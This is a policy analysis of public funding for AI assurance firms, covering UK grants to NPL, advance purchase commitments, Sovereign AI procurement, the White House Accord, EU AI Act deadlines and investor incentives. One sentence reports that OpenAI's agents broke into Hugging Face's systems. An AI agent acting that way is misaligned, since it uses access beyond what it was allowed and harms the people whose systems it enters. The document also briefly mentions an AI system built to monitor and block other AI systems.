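Howell has also studied the tax credits that many American states give to "angels", individuals who invest their own money in start-ups. The credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18% but did not appear to create more high-tech firms or jobs. Much of the extra money went to firms with modest prospects, and some of the deals would have happened anyway. One investor explained the lack of interest in the credits: "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss." A tax credit is different from a loss guarantee or first-loss capital, but the remark gives governments reason to doubt that covering venture investors' losses will attract them.

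### Narrow and open competitions

Grant officials must decide how precisely to describe what they want. The US Air Force used to run SBIR competitions on very specific topics, such as a replacement for a particular kind of aircraft paint. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Howell and her co-authors found that winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt the technology and venture investors more likely to back the firm. Winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on either.

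The open competitions attracted younger firms that had seldom worked for the military, which explains part of the difference. But firms that entered both kinds of competition also gained more from the open ones. For AI assurance, this favours asking firms which failures they can detect rather than giving them a list of tests to build. However, the Air Force was a likely customer for whatever it funded, unlike an agency that only gives grants.

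### Where Britain's £11m went

Nearly all of the £11m AI Assurance Innovation Fund went to NPL's Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT signed the £10.5m contract on 21 January 2026 without a competition, on the grounds that there was no reasonable alternative supplier for technical reasons.

The contract began in April, but NPL was still asking assurance firms, developers, buyers and regulators for evidence until 9 October, to help it decide which testing problems the centre should tackle first (Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). The official launch followed on 10 November, 14 months after the fund's announcement. A firm spending £50,000 a month would have spent £700,000 in that time.

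Firms do not seem to have received any cash yet, as neither DSIT nor NPL appears to have announced a payment to an assurance firm by early December 2026. In January, NPL promised start-ups "expertise and support" in developing and piloting their tools. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the notice for a conference in late September, described the fund as opening for applications.

The fund would have about £0.5m left, enough for two grants of £250,000, if DSIT counts the contract price before VAT. With VAT, the contract is worth £12.6m, more than the whole fund. NPL could also pass some of its own budget on to firms, for example through joint projects.

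The targets in NPL's contract include at least three research outputs a year, and at least three joint research projects or industry events over the whole contract. None of the targets requires a firm to bring a new test to market.

### The case for and against a shared laboratory

The £10.5m could have paid for 42 grants of £250,000, enough for half of the 84 specialist assurance companies that DSIT counted in 2024. If those grants had worked as well as the first awards in Howell's study, about four more firms would have raised venture capital. This is only a rough benchmark for the laboratory, because the American awards were smaller and went to energy firms.

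The laboratory's main advantage is that many firms can use the same work. Suppose it costs £300,000 to find out how accurate a test is, by collecting reference data, repeating the test and working out the margin of error. If 20 firms each did this, the total cost would be £6m, and most of the firms could not afford the £300,000. NPL can do it once and publish the method.

Unlike a grant to a single firm, shared methods would also help buyers across the market, who now struggle to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. techUK argues that without common benchmarks it is hard to verify or compare providers' claims. A little-known firm that scored well on an NPL benchmark could show the result to potential customers.

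Public funding may be especially important for work that everyone should be able to use. Howell and her co-authors found that when American university researchers lost federal money, they published less, partly because the private funders who replaced it kept more control of the results.

Evaluations of grants mostly miss this kind of benefit. The economist Adam Jaffe told the National Academies committee that the case for SBIR rests on market failures, such as benefits that spread to other firms, but that most studies measure only what happens to the winners. The problem is worse for assurance, because patents, revenue and venture capital don't measure safety. Grants might produce four more venture-backed firms without making AI systems safer, and these measures might not capture the value of a benchmark that improved every audit in the country.

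The strongest objection to the laboratory is that it does not fund firms' salaries, and a firm with three months of cash left cannot wait for a better method of measurement. Firms with spare staff, including the big professional-services companies, can more easily join research projects and attend events, so they may benefit more from the laboratory than specialist firms do.

With a laboratory, one organisation also chooses the problems, as the Air Force did in its narrow competitions. NPL's call for evidence reduces the risk of choosing the wrong ones, but 42 firms with their own ideas would probably have worked on a wider range of problems. Because AI systems change quickly, a benchmark that takes two years to build may be designed for models that nobody uses any more.

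NPL can also compete with the firms it is supposed to help. The police, for example, might have hired a private firm to lead the facial recognition tests that NPL ran. NPL would compete less with firms if it developed methods and left the routine testing to them.

The laboratory makes most sense if poor measurement is holding the market back, and grants do if good firms are closing before they can prove themselves. DSIT's list of barriers had included quality but not capital, so choosing the laboratory was at least consistent with that list. Setting aside £2.5m for ten small grants would have tested whether good firms were closing too early, using less than a quarter of the money.

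In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out an extra £120m for AISI, adding again to the government's own testing capacity. The same package includes a £25m challenge fund for British innovators in AI and cyber security, which firms that test the security of AI systems might be able to apply to.

### Which other grants a company could receive

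AISI's £27m Alignment Project awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A second round was due to open in the summer.

DSIT did not say in that announcement whether companies could apply, but AISI's advice that private funders may invest in commercially promising work suggests that some could. The project's supporters include investors such as Ralston's Safe AI Fund, so a researcher who wins a grant may also meet a first investor. The money is for research, however, so a firm that sells audits would have to propose a scientific question to get any.

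AISI's earlier challenge fund was closed to companies. It offered £5m in grants of up to £200,000 to researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* (2025). It gave priority to work that would not happen without the grant, a direct test of additionality. The test is easier to apply to non-profits because they have no investors who might have funded the work instead.

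Sovereign AI, the government's venture fund, also offers grants that companies can apply for. Its *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* (2026) offers £1m to £9m for building something that other British firms can use, and assurance is one of its six focus areas. So far it funds only datasets and automated laboratories. A testing firm could, for example, propose a large dataset of recorded AI failures that others could use to check their tools.

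The terms suit firms that already have backers. A company that plans to profit from the dataset can normally recover up to half its costs, or 70% in special cases, and must cover the rest from private sources. For the minimum £1m grant, it would have to find another £1m, or about £430,000 at the higher rate. The grant does not cover everyday running costs, so it would not help a firm spending £50,000 a month stay open longer. A company can recover all its costs if it gives up any commercial use of the dataset and opens it to everyone.

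The first round offered only £9m and closed in June. The fund planned a larger programme of up to £160m, subject to approval.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received by far the largest public award to a single AI safety organisation in this group. The Canadian and German governments are providing C$300m, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. The money will pay for researchers, an office in Berlin and computing power in Canada, which LawZero needs to build "Scientist AI", a system to monitor other AI systems and block dangerous actions.

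| Programme | Amount | Could a company receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11m, with £10.5m going to NPL | Possibly, if NPL or DSIT offers grants later |
| Alignment Project | Over £27m, 60 projects in the first round | Possibly, for research |
| AISI challenge fund | £5m, up to £200,000 a project | No |
| Sovereign AI asset grants | £9m in the first round, £1m to £9m each | Yes, usually with private money as well |
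| Innovate UK feasibility studies | At least £3m, up to 70% of each project | Yes, if it is small and based in Britain |
| Public funding for LawZero | C$300m | No, it went to one non-profit |

LawZero says it chose to be a non-profit to protect its work from market and government pressure. The claim about government pressure is less convincing now that two governments pay for so much of its work. Its independence from them would depend on how long the money is guaranteed and what conditions come with it.

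If LawZero gives Scientist AI away, companies such as Disseqt that sell monitoring tools could save development costs by building on it, or they could lose customers who no longer need to pay for such tools.

These rules affect a founder's choice between setting up a non-profit and a company. A non-profit can apply to the challenge fund, and it can take Sovereign AI's full-cost grants without giving up planned sales. A company can apply to Innovate UK and sell shares to investors. Few of these grants fund routine testing of other people's systems, so a new assurance firm of either kind would still need customers soon after its first grant ran out.

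## Paying for results and creating customers

A government can help assurance firms find customers by promising to pay for results itself, or by using rules and political pressure to get AI companies to buy assurance.

### Four ways to pay for work

A prize goes to whoever meets a stated target first or best, and the entrants pay for their own attempts. With milestone payments, the buyer divides a project into stages and pays a set sum each time the firm finishes one. In an advance purchase commitment, the buyer promises to buy a product at a set price if somebody develops it. In ordinary procurement, the buyer chooses a supplier first and signs a contract for specified work.

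| Method | When the money arrives | Who loses money if the work fails | Can a firm without cash use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | After success | Every entrant | Only with an investor or a grant |
| Milestone payments | After each stage | The firm for the current stage, the buyer for earlier ones | Yes, if it can afford the first stage |
| Advance purchase commitment | On delivery | The firm and its investors | Only if investors trust the promise |
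| Ordinary procurement | Usually on delivery, sometimes partly in advance | Depends on the contract | Yes, if the buyer pays in advance |

Suppose a firm spends £50,000 a month and needs 20 months to build a testing tool. If the buyer pays only at the end, the firm has to find £1m first. If the buyer pays £250,000 after every five months of successful work, the firm needs only £250,000 at the start, because each payment covers the next stage. But if the firm fails at the third stage, the buyer has spent £500,000 and has no tool.

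### How a promised purchase changes an investor's decision

Suppose this £1m tool has a 30% chance of working, and the firm could then sell £2m of tests, after the cost of running them. An investor who puts up the £1m and receives everything the firm earns would get back £0.6m on average, and so declines. If the state promises to buy £5m of tests once the tool works, the average rises to £1.5m and the investor accepts.

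To break even on average, the investor needs a working tool to bring in at least £3.33m. The state could add £1.33m to the £2m of private sales, which would cost it £0.4m on average because it pays only if the tool works. A £0.4m development grant would cost the state the same on average and have the same effect on the investor.

The grant and the promise have different effects when officials misjudge the firm. If the real chance of success is only 10%, officials who gave the grant have probably wasted £0.4m. An investor who knows the odds would turn down the £5m promise, because it would be worth only £0.5m on average. The promise attracts investors who think the chance is at least 20%, so it rewards good judgment, whereas a loss guarantee is worth most to investors who choose badly.

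The promise loses value if the money comes late or investors doubt it will be paid. An investor who wants 20% a year and expects payment in three years would value the average £1.5m at about £0.87m today and decline. The state would have to promise nearly £5.8m to attract that investor. An investor who expected prompt payment but saw a 40% chance that a later government would cancel the purchase would also decline.

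An advance promise also protects the firm from having to sell at too low a price. Once the firm has spent £1m on the tool, a buyer can offer little more than the cost of running the tests, and the firm may have to accept. Investors who foresee this will not put up the £1m. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) presents advance commitments as a solution. The problem could be serious for assurance firms whose tools only a handful of AI developers would use.

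A £5m prize could attract several firms. If three firms each spent £1m on separate attempts, there would be a 66% chance of at least one succeeding. Each firm would have a 22% chance of winning, worth about £1.1m, so all three would enter. A fourth would stay out, because its chance of winning would be worth only £0.95m. The state would pay £3.3m on average and be more than twice as likely to get the tool as with one firm. But three teams of testers would do similar work in a field where firms already struggle to find skilled staff.

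### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-documented advance purchase commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5bn towards vaccines for low-income countries. Manufacturers received $7 a dose at first and $3.50 later, according to *Market-driven, value-based, advance commitment (MVAC)*, a proposal for a similar scheme for tuberculosis drugs.

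The extra $3.50 was meant to repay companies for building factories, and the lower price was an estimate of the cost of making one more dose. In return, manufacturers agreed to supply set quantities at the lower price in later years. According to *Global Financing and Long-Term Technical Assistance for Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis*, the donors wanted 200 million doses a year by 2015. At $3.50 a dose, $1.5bn would cover the extra payment on about 430 million doses, or a little over two years' supply at that rate.

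*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that companies had developed three vaccines, which over 150 million children had received, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. If the commitment caused all of that, donors paid about $2,100 per life saved, not counting what the vaccines cost at the lower price. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of outside reviews of the paper, suggests further checks on its estimates.

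The size of the commitment's effect is disputed. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* notes that GSK and Pfizer had vaccines on the market just before the commitment began, so it cannot have prompted them to start their research. An external evaluation found too little evidence that it had sped up research, and found that it had not created price competition. The evaluators credited it with increasing supply and vaccination, according to *Progress, impacts and lessons from market shaping in the past decade*.

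Until 2019 only two manufacturers had World Health Organization approval for a pneumococcal conjugate vaccine. Pneumococcal vaccines made up about 43% of vaccine spending between 2016 and 2020 by Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, according to *Development strategy and lessons learned for a 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine*. *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* (Light, 2005) criticised an early plan for donors to commit in advance to buying vaccines. The plan would have offered companies about as much revenue as a major Western drug earns.

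Even if the commitment caused only a quarter of the benefit, it cost about $8,600 per life saved, which is still cheap. So there is good evidence that a guaranteed price can get an existing product made in quantity and used, but much weaker evidence that one can get companies to invent something. Invention is what a government would want from firms whose testing tools do not work yet.

The vaccine makers that benefited most were large companies that could pay for factories and wait for sales. Officials could also state in advance what a vaccine had to do, which is harder to do for an AI safety test.

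Kremer and colleagues found in their 2022 model that the best terms depend heavily on how far along a product is in development. The proposal for tuberculosis drugs, which were mostly at an early stage, would pay more for drugs that met more of the target. An assurance scheme could similarly pay part of the price for a tool that detected some of the listed failures.

### The Social Market Foundation's proposal

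In a 2024 paper for the Social Market Foundation, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed that DSIT spend an initial £50m on pull payments for AI assurance. DSIT would first commission a study of which kind of payment suited which technology. A team of AI specialists, economists and contract experts would then run the programme. Private donors would add to the public money, for example by contributing at least £500,000 towards a £1m prize.

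The paper's main example was a £10m prize for ways to prove facts about an AI model without revealing private information. A developer could show that its training data contained nothing sensitive without letting the auditor see the data. This would address the problem of access, which extra capital for assurance firms cannot fix. But developers would not have to use the winning method. A promise to pay for the first 50 audits that used it would reward adoption as well.

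Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways support their case with NASA's Lunar Lander Challenge, in which $2m in prizes led to $20m of investment. The $20m may include money the teams would have spent anyway, and rival teams may have paid for much the same work.

The paper acknowledges that DSIT could not guarantee that the money would reach small firms, but predicts that start-ups would compete harder because large companies have safer ways to earn money. Start-ups would still need cash while they worked, and the paper's separate proposal for £10m of seed grants and free computing time would help with that.

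DSIT does not appear to have adopted the plan. Its £11m innovation fund was about a fifth of the proposed sum and went mostly to NPL. The nearest British equivalent is a procurement scheme that the government launched in August 2026.

### Sovereign AI's procurement scheme

Sovereign AI has up to £100m to spend on research and development contracts with British AI companies. According to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026), contracts range from £250,000 to £10m, and most should be worth £1m to £3m. Applicants do not need a minimum turnover or cash reserve. Companies keep the intellectual property they create, and they may receive money in advance if they could not otherwise afford to take part.

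One of the first four competitions is close to assurance. HM Treasury calls it "Agent security and resilience testing", and the National Cyber Security Centre is helping to run it. Companies will develop ways to assess and reduce the risks of AI agents. A testing firm could therefore apply with its main product, but a company that blocks attacks on agents without assessing anything could probably apply too. The other three competitions concern the health service, defence systems and efficient computing.

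£100m would pay for 33 to 100 contracts of £1m to £3m each. If a quarter of the money went to the competition on agents, that would pay for about 8 to 25 contracts, and any later competitions would reduce that share. Even eight contracts would be a large addition to a market with 84 specialist firms.

In the testing tool example, a £1m contract paid in advance would cover the whole cost of development, so the firm could go ahead without an investor. This makes the scheme much more useful than a prize to a firm without revenue. However, the state would lose £1m each time a tool failed, and would pay £3.3m on average for each working tool. Officials must also choose which firms to fund, and will sometimes be wrong.

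The contracts cover development and trials before wider use, so a firm would still have to find buyers afterwards. Having the government as a first customer might help, particularly if the firm could publish how well its tests predicted failures in a public service.

### The White House Accord

A government can also create demand by getting companies to buy assurance with their own money. On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI. The companies committed to four layers of checks:

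- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The Accord set no dates, but on 3 December the White House announced that the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December (CNA, 2026). The companies also promised to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by the same date. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has replaced xAI on the list.

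The Accord is voluntary. According to National Law Review, it includes no penalties, names no supervising agency, sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require companies to publish the results. It also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

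The companies have more money than almost any other possible customer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years to have outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Anthropic's share is about $200m a year, more than the $146m that the six assurance start-ups discussed earlier raised in total. But the money supports a team led by a division of Accenture, a very large company.

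In November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked the agreements to its commitments under the Accord. It is unclear how much the Accord contributed to such agreements, because Anthropic announced its partnership 11 days before the signing and OpenAI's chief executive had already promised similar access.

### The EU's timetable for high-risk AI

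The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules for high-risk systems have not taken effect yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit decisions, education and policing. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to safety-related AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

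A firm that spends £50,000 a month and had planned for the original August 2026 date must find another £800,000 to last until December 2027. The delay also lowers what investors will pay. In the earlier example of a £5m tool that would be worth £12m if testing became compulsory, a 16-month wait cuts the present value of the £12m to about £9.4m for an investor who wants a 20% annual return. The average gain from investing now would fall from £1.5m to £0.2m.

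The new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again, which gives investors more certainty than before. But companies can avoid some of the rules by launching early, because systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies tempted to launch early that a later redesign would end the exemption.

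The bigger limit on demand is that most companies may assess their own high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that providers of every type of system listed in Annex III, except biometric ones, must use internal checks with no outside body. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may also check their own systems if they fully apply the official standards. If suitable standards are still missing in December 2027, those providers will have to use an approved assessor, so further delay could bring assessors more work.

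Private assessors would not get part of that work, because public authorities assess biometric systems intended for the police, immigration services and EU institutions. For products such as medical devices, existing product laws determine whether an outside body takes part in the assessment.

| Rule | Start date | Outside assessment | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Yes, with no set scope or end date | None |
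| AI Act, biometric systems | 2 December 2027 | Only if the provider has not fully applied official standards | Fines |
| AI Act, other Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 | No | Fines |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | If the law for that product requires it | Fines |

An assurance firm could still sell software and advice to providers that assess themselves. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III, taking into account whether there are enough approved assessors. Investors may not fund new assessors until the Commission extends the requirement, which it may not do until there are more assessors. Public money for assessors would be easier to justify if the Commission agreed to expand the requirement once capacity reached a stated level.

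### What investors can infer from voluntary demand

Since the Accord, leading developers have agreed to give outsiders unusual access. OpenAI's assessors can see source code, training data and versions of models saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An investor can reasonably conclude that a firm with good technical staff might now be able to test systems it could not have accessed a year ago.

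However, an agreement to assess a company does not necessarily bring in revenue. METR is a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, and Anthropic has discussed evaluations that METR would fund itself. A CNBC article, republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), described such evaluators as mostly non-profits. Much of the new work may therefore go to organisations that investors cannot buy shares in.

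The deadline also favours established firms. The White House announced it on 3 December, which gave the companies four weeks to hire someone. A start-up with no record of testing advanced models had little chance of winning that work, although it might become a subcontractor.

Investors should care more about whether customers will renew. Suppose a testing firm earns £3m a year from one AI developer. If the developer has a 90% chance of renewing each year, the firm can expect £30m in total. If the chance is 70%, it can expect only £10m. A legal duty to hire an auditor would make renewal more likely, though the developer could still switch to another auditor. Under a voluntary promise, the developer could also stop buying audits.

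Political pressure might not last either. OpenAI announced its four agreements after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and in the same week that California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. A company that hires auditors after a scandal may spend less once public attention moves on. The Accord also covers only six companies, so it is weak evidence about whether hospitals, banks or councils will pay for assurance.

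An investor might still see the Accord as a sign that compulsory audits are more likely. The £5m tool from the earlier example would break even on average if the chance of compulsory testing were about 36%. An investor who had put that chance at 30% might now raise that estimate enough to invest, but Trump's preference for self-policing is a reason to be cautious. Renewals in late 2027 would be better evidence of lasting demand than the first contracts, especially if the companies renewed without another scandal or a new law.

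## Whether investors push assurance firms towards fast growth

When a government shares a fund's losses or gains, private managers usually still choose the firms. The worry is that investors would steer assurance firms, even with public money, towards products that speed up deployment, because venture funds depend on a few very large exits and these products sell faster than work that might stop deployment. The evidence that funds depend on large exits is much better than the evidence that investors steer firms this way.

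### A sound firm that loses its investors money

Suppose a testing firm takes in £5m a year from audits. It keeps its customers and makes a small profit, but it can grow only as fast as it can hire, so buyers would pay about three times its yearly revenue, or £15m. A venture fund paid £2m for 20% of the firm, and later funding rounds cut that stake to 10%. The stake is now worth £1.5m, so the fund has lost a quarter of its money even though the firm does good work.

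According to the OECD's *Leveraging venture capital for SMEs*, venture funds look for companies that can return 35% to 40% a year within a fixed period. At that rate, a £2m investment has to grow to £12m to £15m in six years. For a 10% stake to be worth that much, the firm would need about £40m to £50m of revenue if it were valued at the same multiple of revenue, which is eight to ten times its current revenue.

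A firm that sells software can grow with far fewer staff. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, was valued at about $85.5m in 2025, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026). In March 2026 it had just over 20 employees, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* (2026).

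Public money can make investors depend more or less on the biggest winners. The table applies the terms worked out earlier to the £100m example fund, which is equally likely to end at £50m, £100m or £250m, and to a fund of steady audit firms that ends at £110m.

| Terms | Share of investors' average payout that comes from the £250m outcome | Investors' multiple if the fund ends at £110m | Certain end value that investors would find as attractive as the example fund |
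|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | 62.5% | 1.10 | £133m |
| First-loss capital, £80m private and £20m public | 61% | 1.10 | £138m |
| Guarantee of 75% of losses, £100m private | 57% | 1.10 | £146m |
| Leveraged fund, £50m private and £50m public | 87% | 0.72 | £141m |

First-loss capital pays investors more when the fund does badly and doesn't reduce their gains, so they depend slightly less on the best outcome. Leverage makes them depend on it much more. A leveraged fund that ends at £110m owes the state £74m, which leaves £36m for investors who put in £50m, so its managers can't rely on dependable firms that grow slowly.

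The last column shows how much each set of terms encourages investors to gamble. Suppose managers could instead build a fund of steady firms that was certain to end at £140m, £6.7m more than the example fund's average. Pro rata investors and those with first-loss capital would choose the steady firms. Leveraged investors would choose the gamble, because on average it would bring them £1.3m more, although the state would get £8m less.

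Investors with a guarantee would also gamble, for the reasons given earlier, even though the best outcome provides the smallest share of their payout. In this example, first-loss capital encourages gambling least because the layer of public money is thin.

These results apply to funds that buy shares. A leveraged fund that makes loans, as most American ones do, does not have this reason to avoid steady firms.

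### What customers buy quickly

Suppose a bank expects an AI agent for customer service to earn it £3m a year. A tool that blocks a common attack would let the bank launch six months sooner, so the bank would pay up to £1.5m for it. A deeper test has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would cost the bank £2m and its customers £8m. The test is worth £1m on average to the bank and its customers combined, but only £0.2m to the bank. If the test delays the launch by a month, the bank loses £0.25m of earnings, which is more than the test is worth to it.

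Security companies advertise their products in much the same terms. When Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced that it would buy Protect AI, which secures AI models and applications, it promised customers the "secure pursuit of AI innovation with confidence". A year later Palo Alto Networks (2026) bought Portkey, whose software monitors and controls AI agents, to help customers "accelerate AI innovation with confidence".

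A tool advertised as speeding up launches may do so by removing a real danger, so the advertising is weak evidence about what the tool does, though it is better evidence about what customers want to hear.

Some investors back firms whose work could delay a release. Alice, an Israeli firm, tries to break new AI models before Anthropic, Google and Cohere release them. It raised $140m in August 2026, according to the journalist Cristian Dina (2026) in *Schwartz*. Estimates of its value ranged from $700m to almost $1bn. But Alice also helps businesses test AI systems they already use, and the size of the round does not show which work attracted the investors.

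Developers can also limit how much a test finds by giving the tester little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but was given only four. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard that says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

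SecureBio has no shareholders, so venture investors cannot have caused its rushed test. The pressure came from the customer's release date. Replacing venture capital with government grants would not remove that pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the same article, thinks only a legal requirement for outside evaluation would change the balance of power.

### How investors influence a firm

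Investors have the most influence when they decide which firms to fund. Founders plan for this, so a firm may drop its less profitable ideas before any investor asks it to.

After investing, a fund can influence a firm through its board. Apax Digital, which led Alice's round, took a board seat. But the need to raise another round may influence a firm more than its directors do. A firm with £1m left might have to choose between building a chatbot filter that would bring in sales within a year and a tool for detecting deception in advanced models, which three developers might buy in three years' time. The founders have a reason to build the filter even if no director tells them to, because without sales they may not be able to raise more money.

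Investors can also press for a sale. They usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and staff receive anything. If investors have put £10m into a firm and a buyer offers £12m, they can take £10m, leaving £2m for everyone else. Investors whose fund is about to close may want the cash, while the founders may want to stay independent. Jesse Fried and Brian Broughman have studied how venture investors persuade founders in such cases (cited in Dev, 2021, *Public Entrepreneurial Finance around the Globe*).

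All this makes it plausible that investors steer assurance firms, but there is little direct evidence from the assurance sector. None of the six firms in the earlier table of funding rounds mainly works on the problems that Kraprayoon expects companies to neglect. That could be because investors steer them, but it would also happen if investors had no influence and firms followed their customers. Nobody seems to have compared similar assurance firms with and without venture backing.

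### What happened to the firms that were sold

Security companies have bought many of the firms that sell tools for testing and protecting AI. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight such deals in the 18 months to autumn 2025, worth about $2.5bn in total. Two later sales, of Promptfoo and Haize Labs, are more relevant to independent testing.

| Firm | Buyer | Date | Price | What the buyer did or planned |
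|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | July 2025 | $650m | Made it part of a wider AI security product |
| Lakera | Check Point | 2025 | About $300m | Planned to build its AI security centre around it |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | 2025 | About $250m | Added its monitoring of AI use to an existing security product |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | 2025 | $180m | Added its defences to a security suite |
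| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced March 2026 | Not disclosed | Planned to build its tools into OpenAI's platform for AI agents |
| Haize Labs | Beacon Software | September 2026 | Not disclosed | Turned the team into an in-house AI research group |

The sale of Haize Labs is the clearest case of a firm leaving independent testing. The firm had worked on red-teaming and safeguards with leading AI developers, sold monitoring tools to large companies, and helped small businesses for free. Beacon, a Toronto company that owns 45 software businesses, announced the purchase on 17 September, twelve days before the White House Accord. According to *'No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500'* (Dina, 2026), Haize's chief executive, Leonard Tang, now leads the AI system that Beacon is installing across those businesses.

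Promptfoo's case is less clear. Developers use its tools to compare AI models, including those made by OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Google. OpenAI (2026) said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, and keep developing the free, open-source version. Anyone can inspect that code, so users could notice a test that favoured OpenAI's models and keep using an older version. But OpenAI could still put its best new tests only into Frontier. If OpenAI tests its own agents with Promptfoo, that is no longer third-party assurance.

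Most of the other firms sold security software and did not publish judgments on AI systems, so their sale removed little independent assessment. DBTA's *Palo Alto Networks Officially Acquires Protect AI* reports that Protect AI's chief executive became a vice-president in charge of the product that absorbed the firm. Otto reports that Check Point intended Lakera's team to speed up its own research. These firms' tools may well reach more customers than before they were sold.

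Sales like these also affect what investors look for. A 10% stake in Protect AI would have been worth $65m at the reported price, compared with £1.5m for 10% of the audit firm in the example, even if both firms were equally good at finding faults.

Investors may not have been the main reason for the sales. Forrester suggests that small vendors struggle to meet different countries' rules on where data and technology must be based, and that their customers' budgets are tight. Buyers also had reasons, such as getting skilled staff and not wanting to be the only large vendor without an AI security product. Buying continued in 2026, when Akamai agreed to pay about $205m for LayerX, which secures AI tools and browsers, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026).

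Security companies can also gain influence over a firm without buying it outright. According to Dina's report on Alice, SentinelOne, which had bought Prompt Security, reportedly took a stake in Alice. SentinelOne sells to many of the same customers as Alice, so it may benefit if Alice does well and also if Alice doesn't compete with it.

### Whether public money changes what gets funded

*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) is the best-known comparison of public and private venture capital. It found that firms with both public and private investors received more money than firms with only private investors, and much more than firms with only public ones. Countries and periods with more public venture capital also had more venture-backed firms and more money per firm. This suggests that public money mostly adds to private investment.

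Firms with mixed funding were also more likely to reach a successful exit. Brander and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extra money.

*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010), the working paper, gives more detail than the published article, although its estimates differ. It covers 21,852 firms in 25 countries that first received venture capital between 2000 and 2008. Of these, 1,918 had some government-backed money, and 18.9% of those firms reached an exit, compared with 15.3% of the firms with only private investors.

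The chance of an exit varied with the government's share of the funding. For a typical firm, the estimates imply a chance of roughly 22% if the government supplied less than half the money, 12% if it supplied more than half but not all, and 15% if all the money was private. Firms with only public funding did about as well as those with only private funding.

Brander and colleagues checked whether the pattern arose only because governments picked better firms. They compared times and places with more and less public money, since the amount available affects a firm's funding but not its quality. The pattern remained, though they warn that they had no natural experiment.

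The advantage of a small public share came from government-supported private funds, not government-owned ones. One suggested reason is that state-owned funds have several goals, which may get in the way of private investors' pursuit of profit. The poor results for majority public funding came mainly from years when private venture capital was plentiful. AI firms are in such a period now, since more than half of all venture money was going to AI by late 2025, according to the OECD.

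Other studies found similar results. *The performance of government-backed venture capital investments* (2025) covers more than 20,000 European deals from 2000 to 2018. Companies backed directly by public investors did worse than those with private investors. Companies backed through private funds that received public money did better, but only because officials had chosen well-connected funds. *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008) found signs that public funds in Canada displaced private ones and helped companies less.

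A safety-minded government should be careful with these findings, because Brander, Du and Hellmann counted a firm as successful if it listed on a stock exchange or another company bought it. They excluded exits they knew had lost money, but they knew the price of only 23% of exits. Protect AI counts as a success by this measure, and so would Haize Labs unless researchers learned that it had sold for less than its investors put in. An audit firm that stayed independent for 20 years and paid its owners a steady profit would count as a failure.

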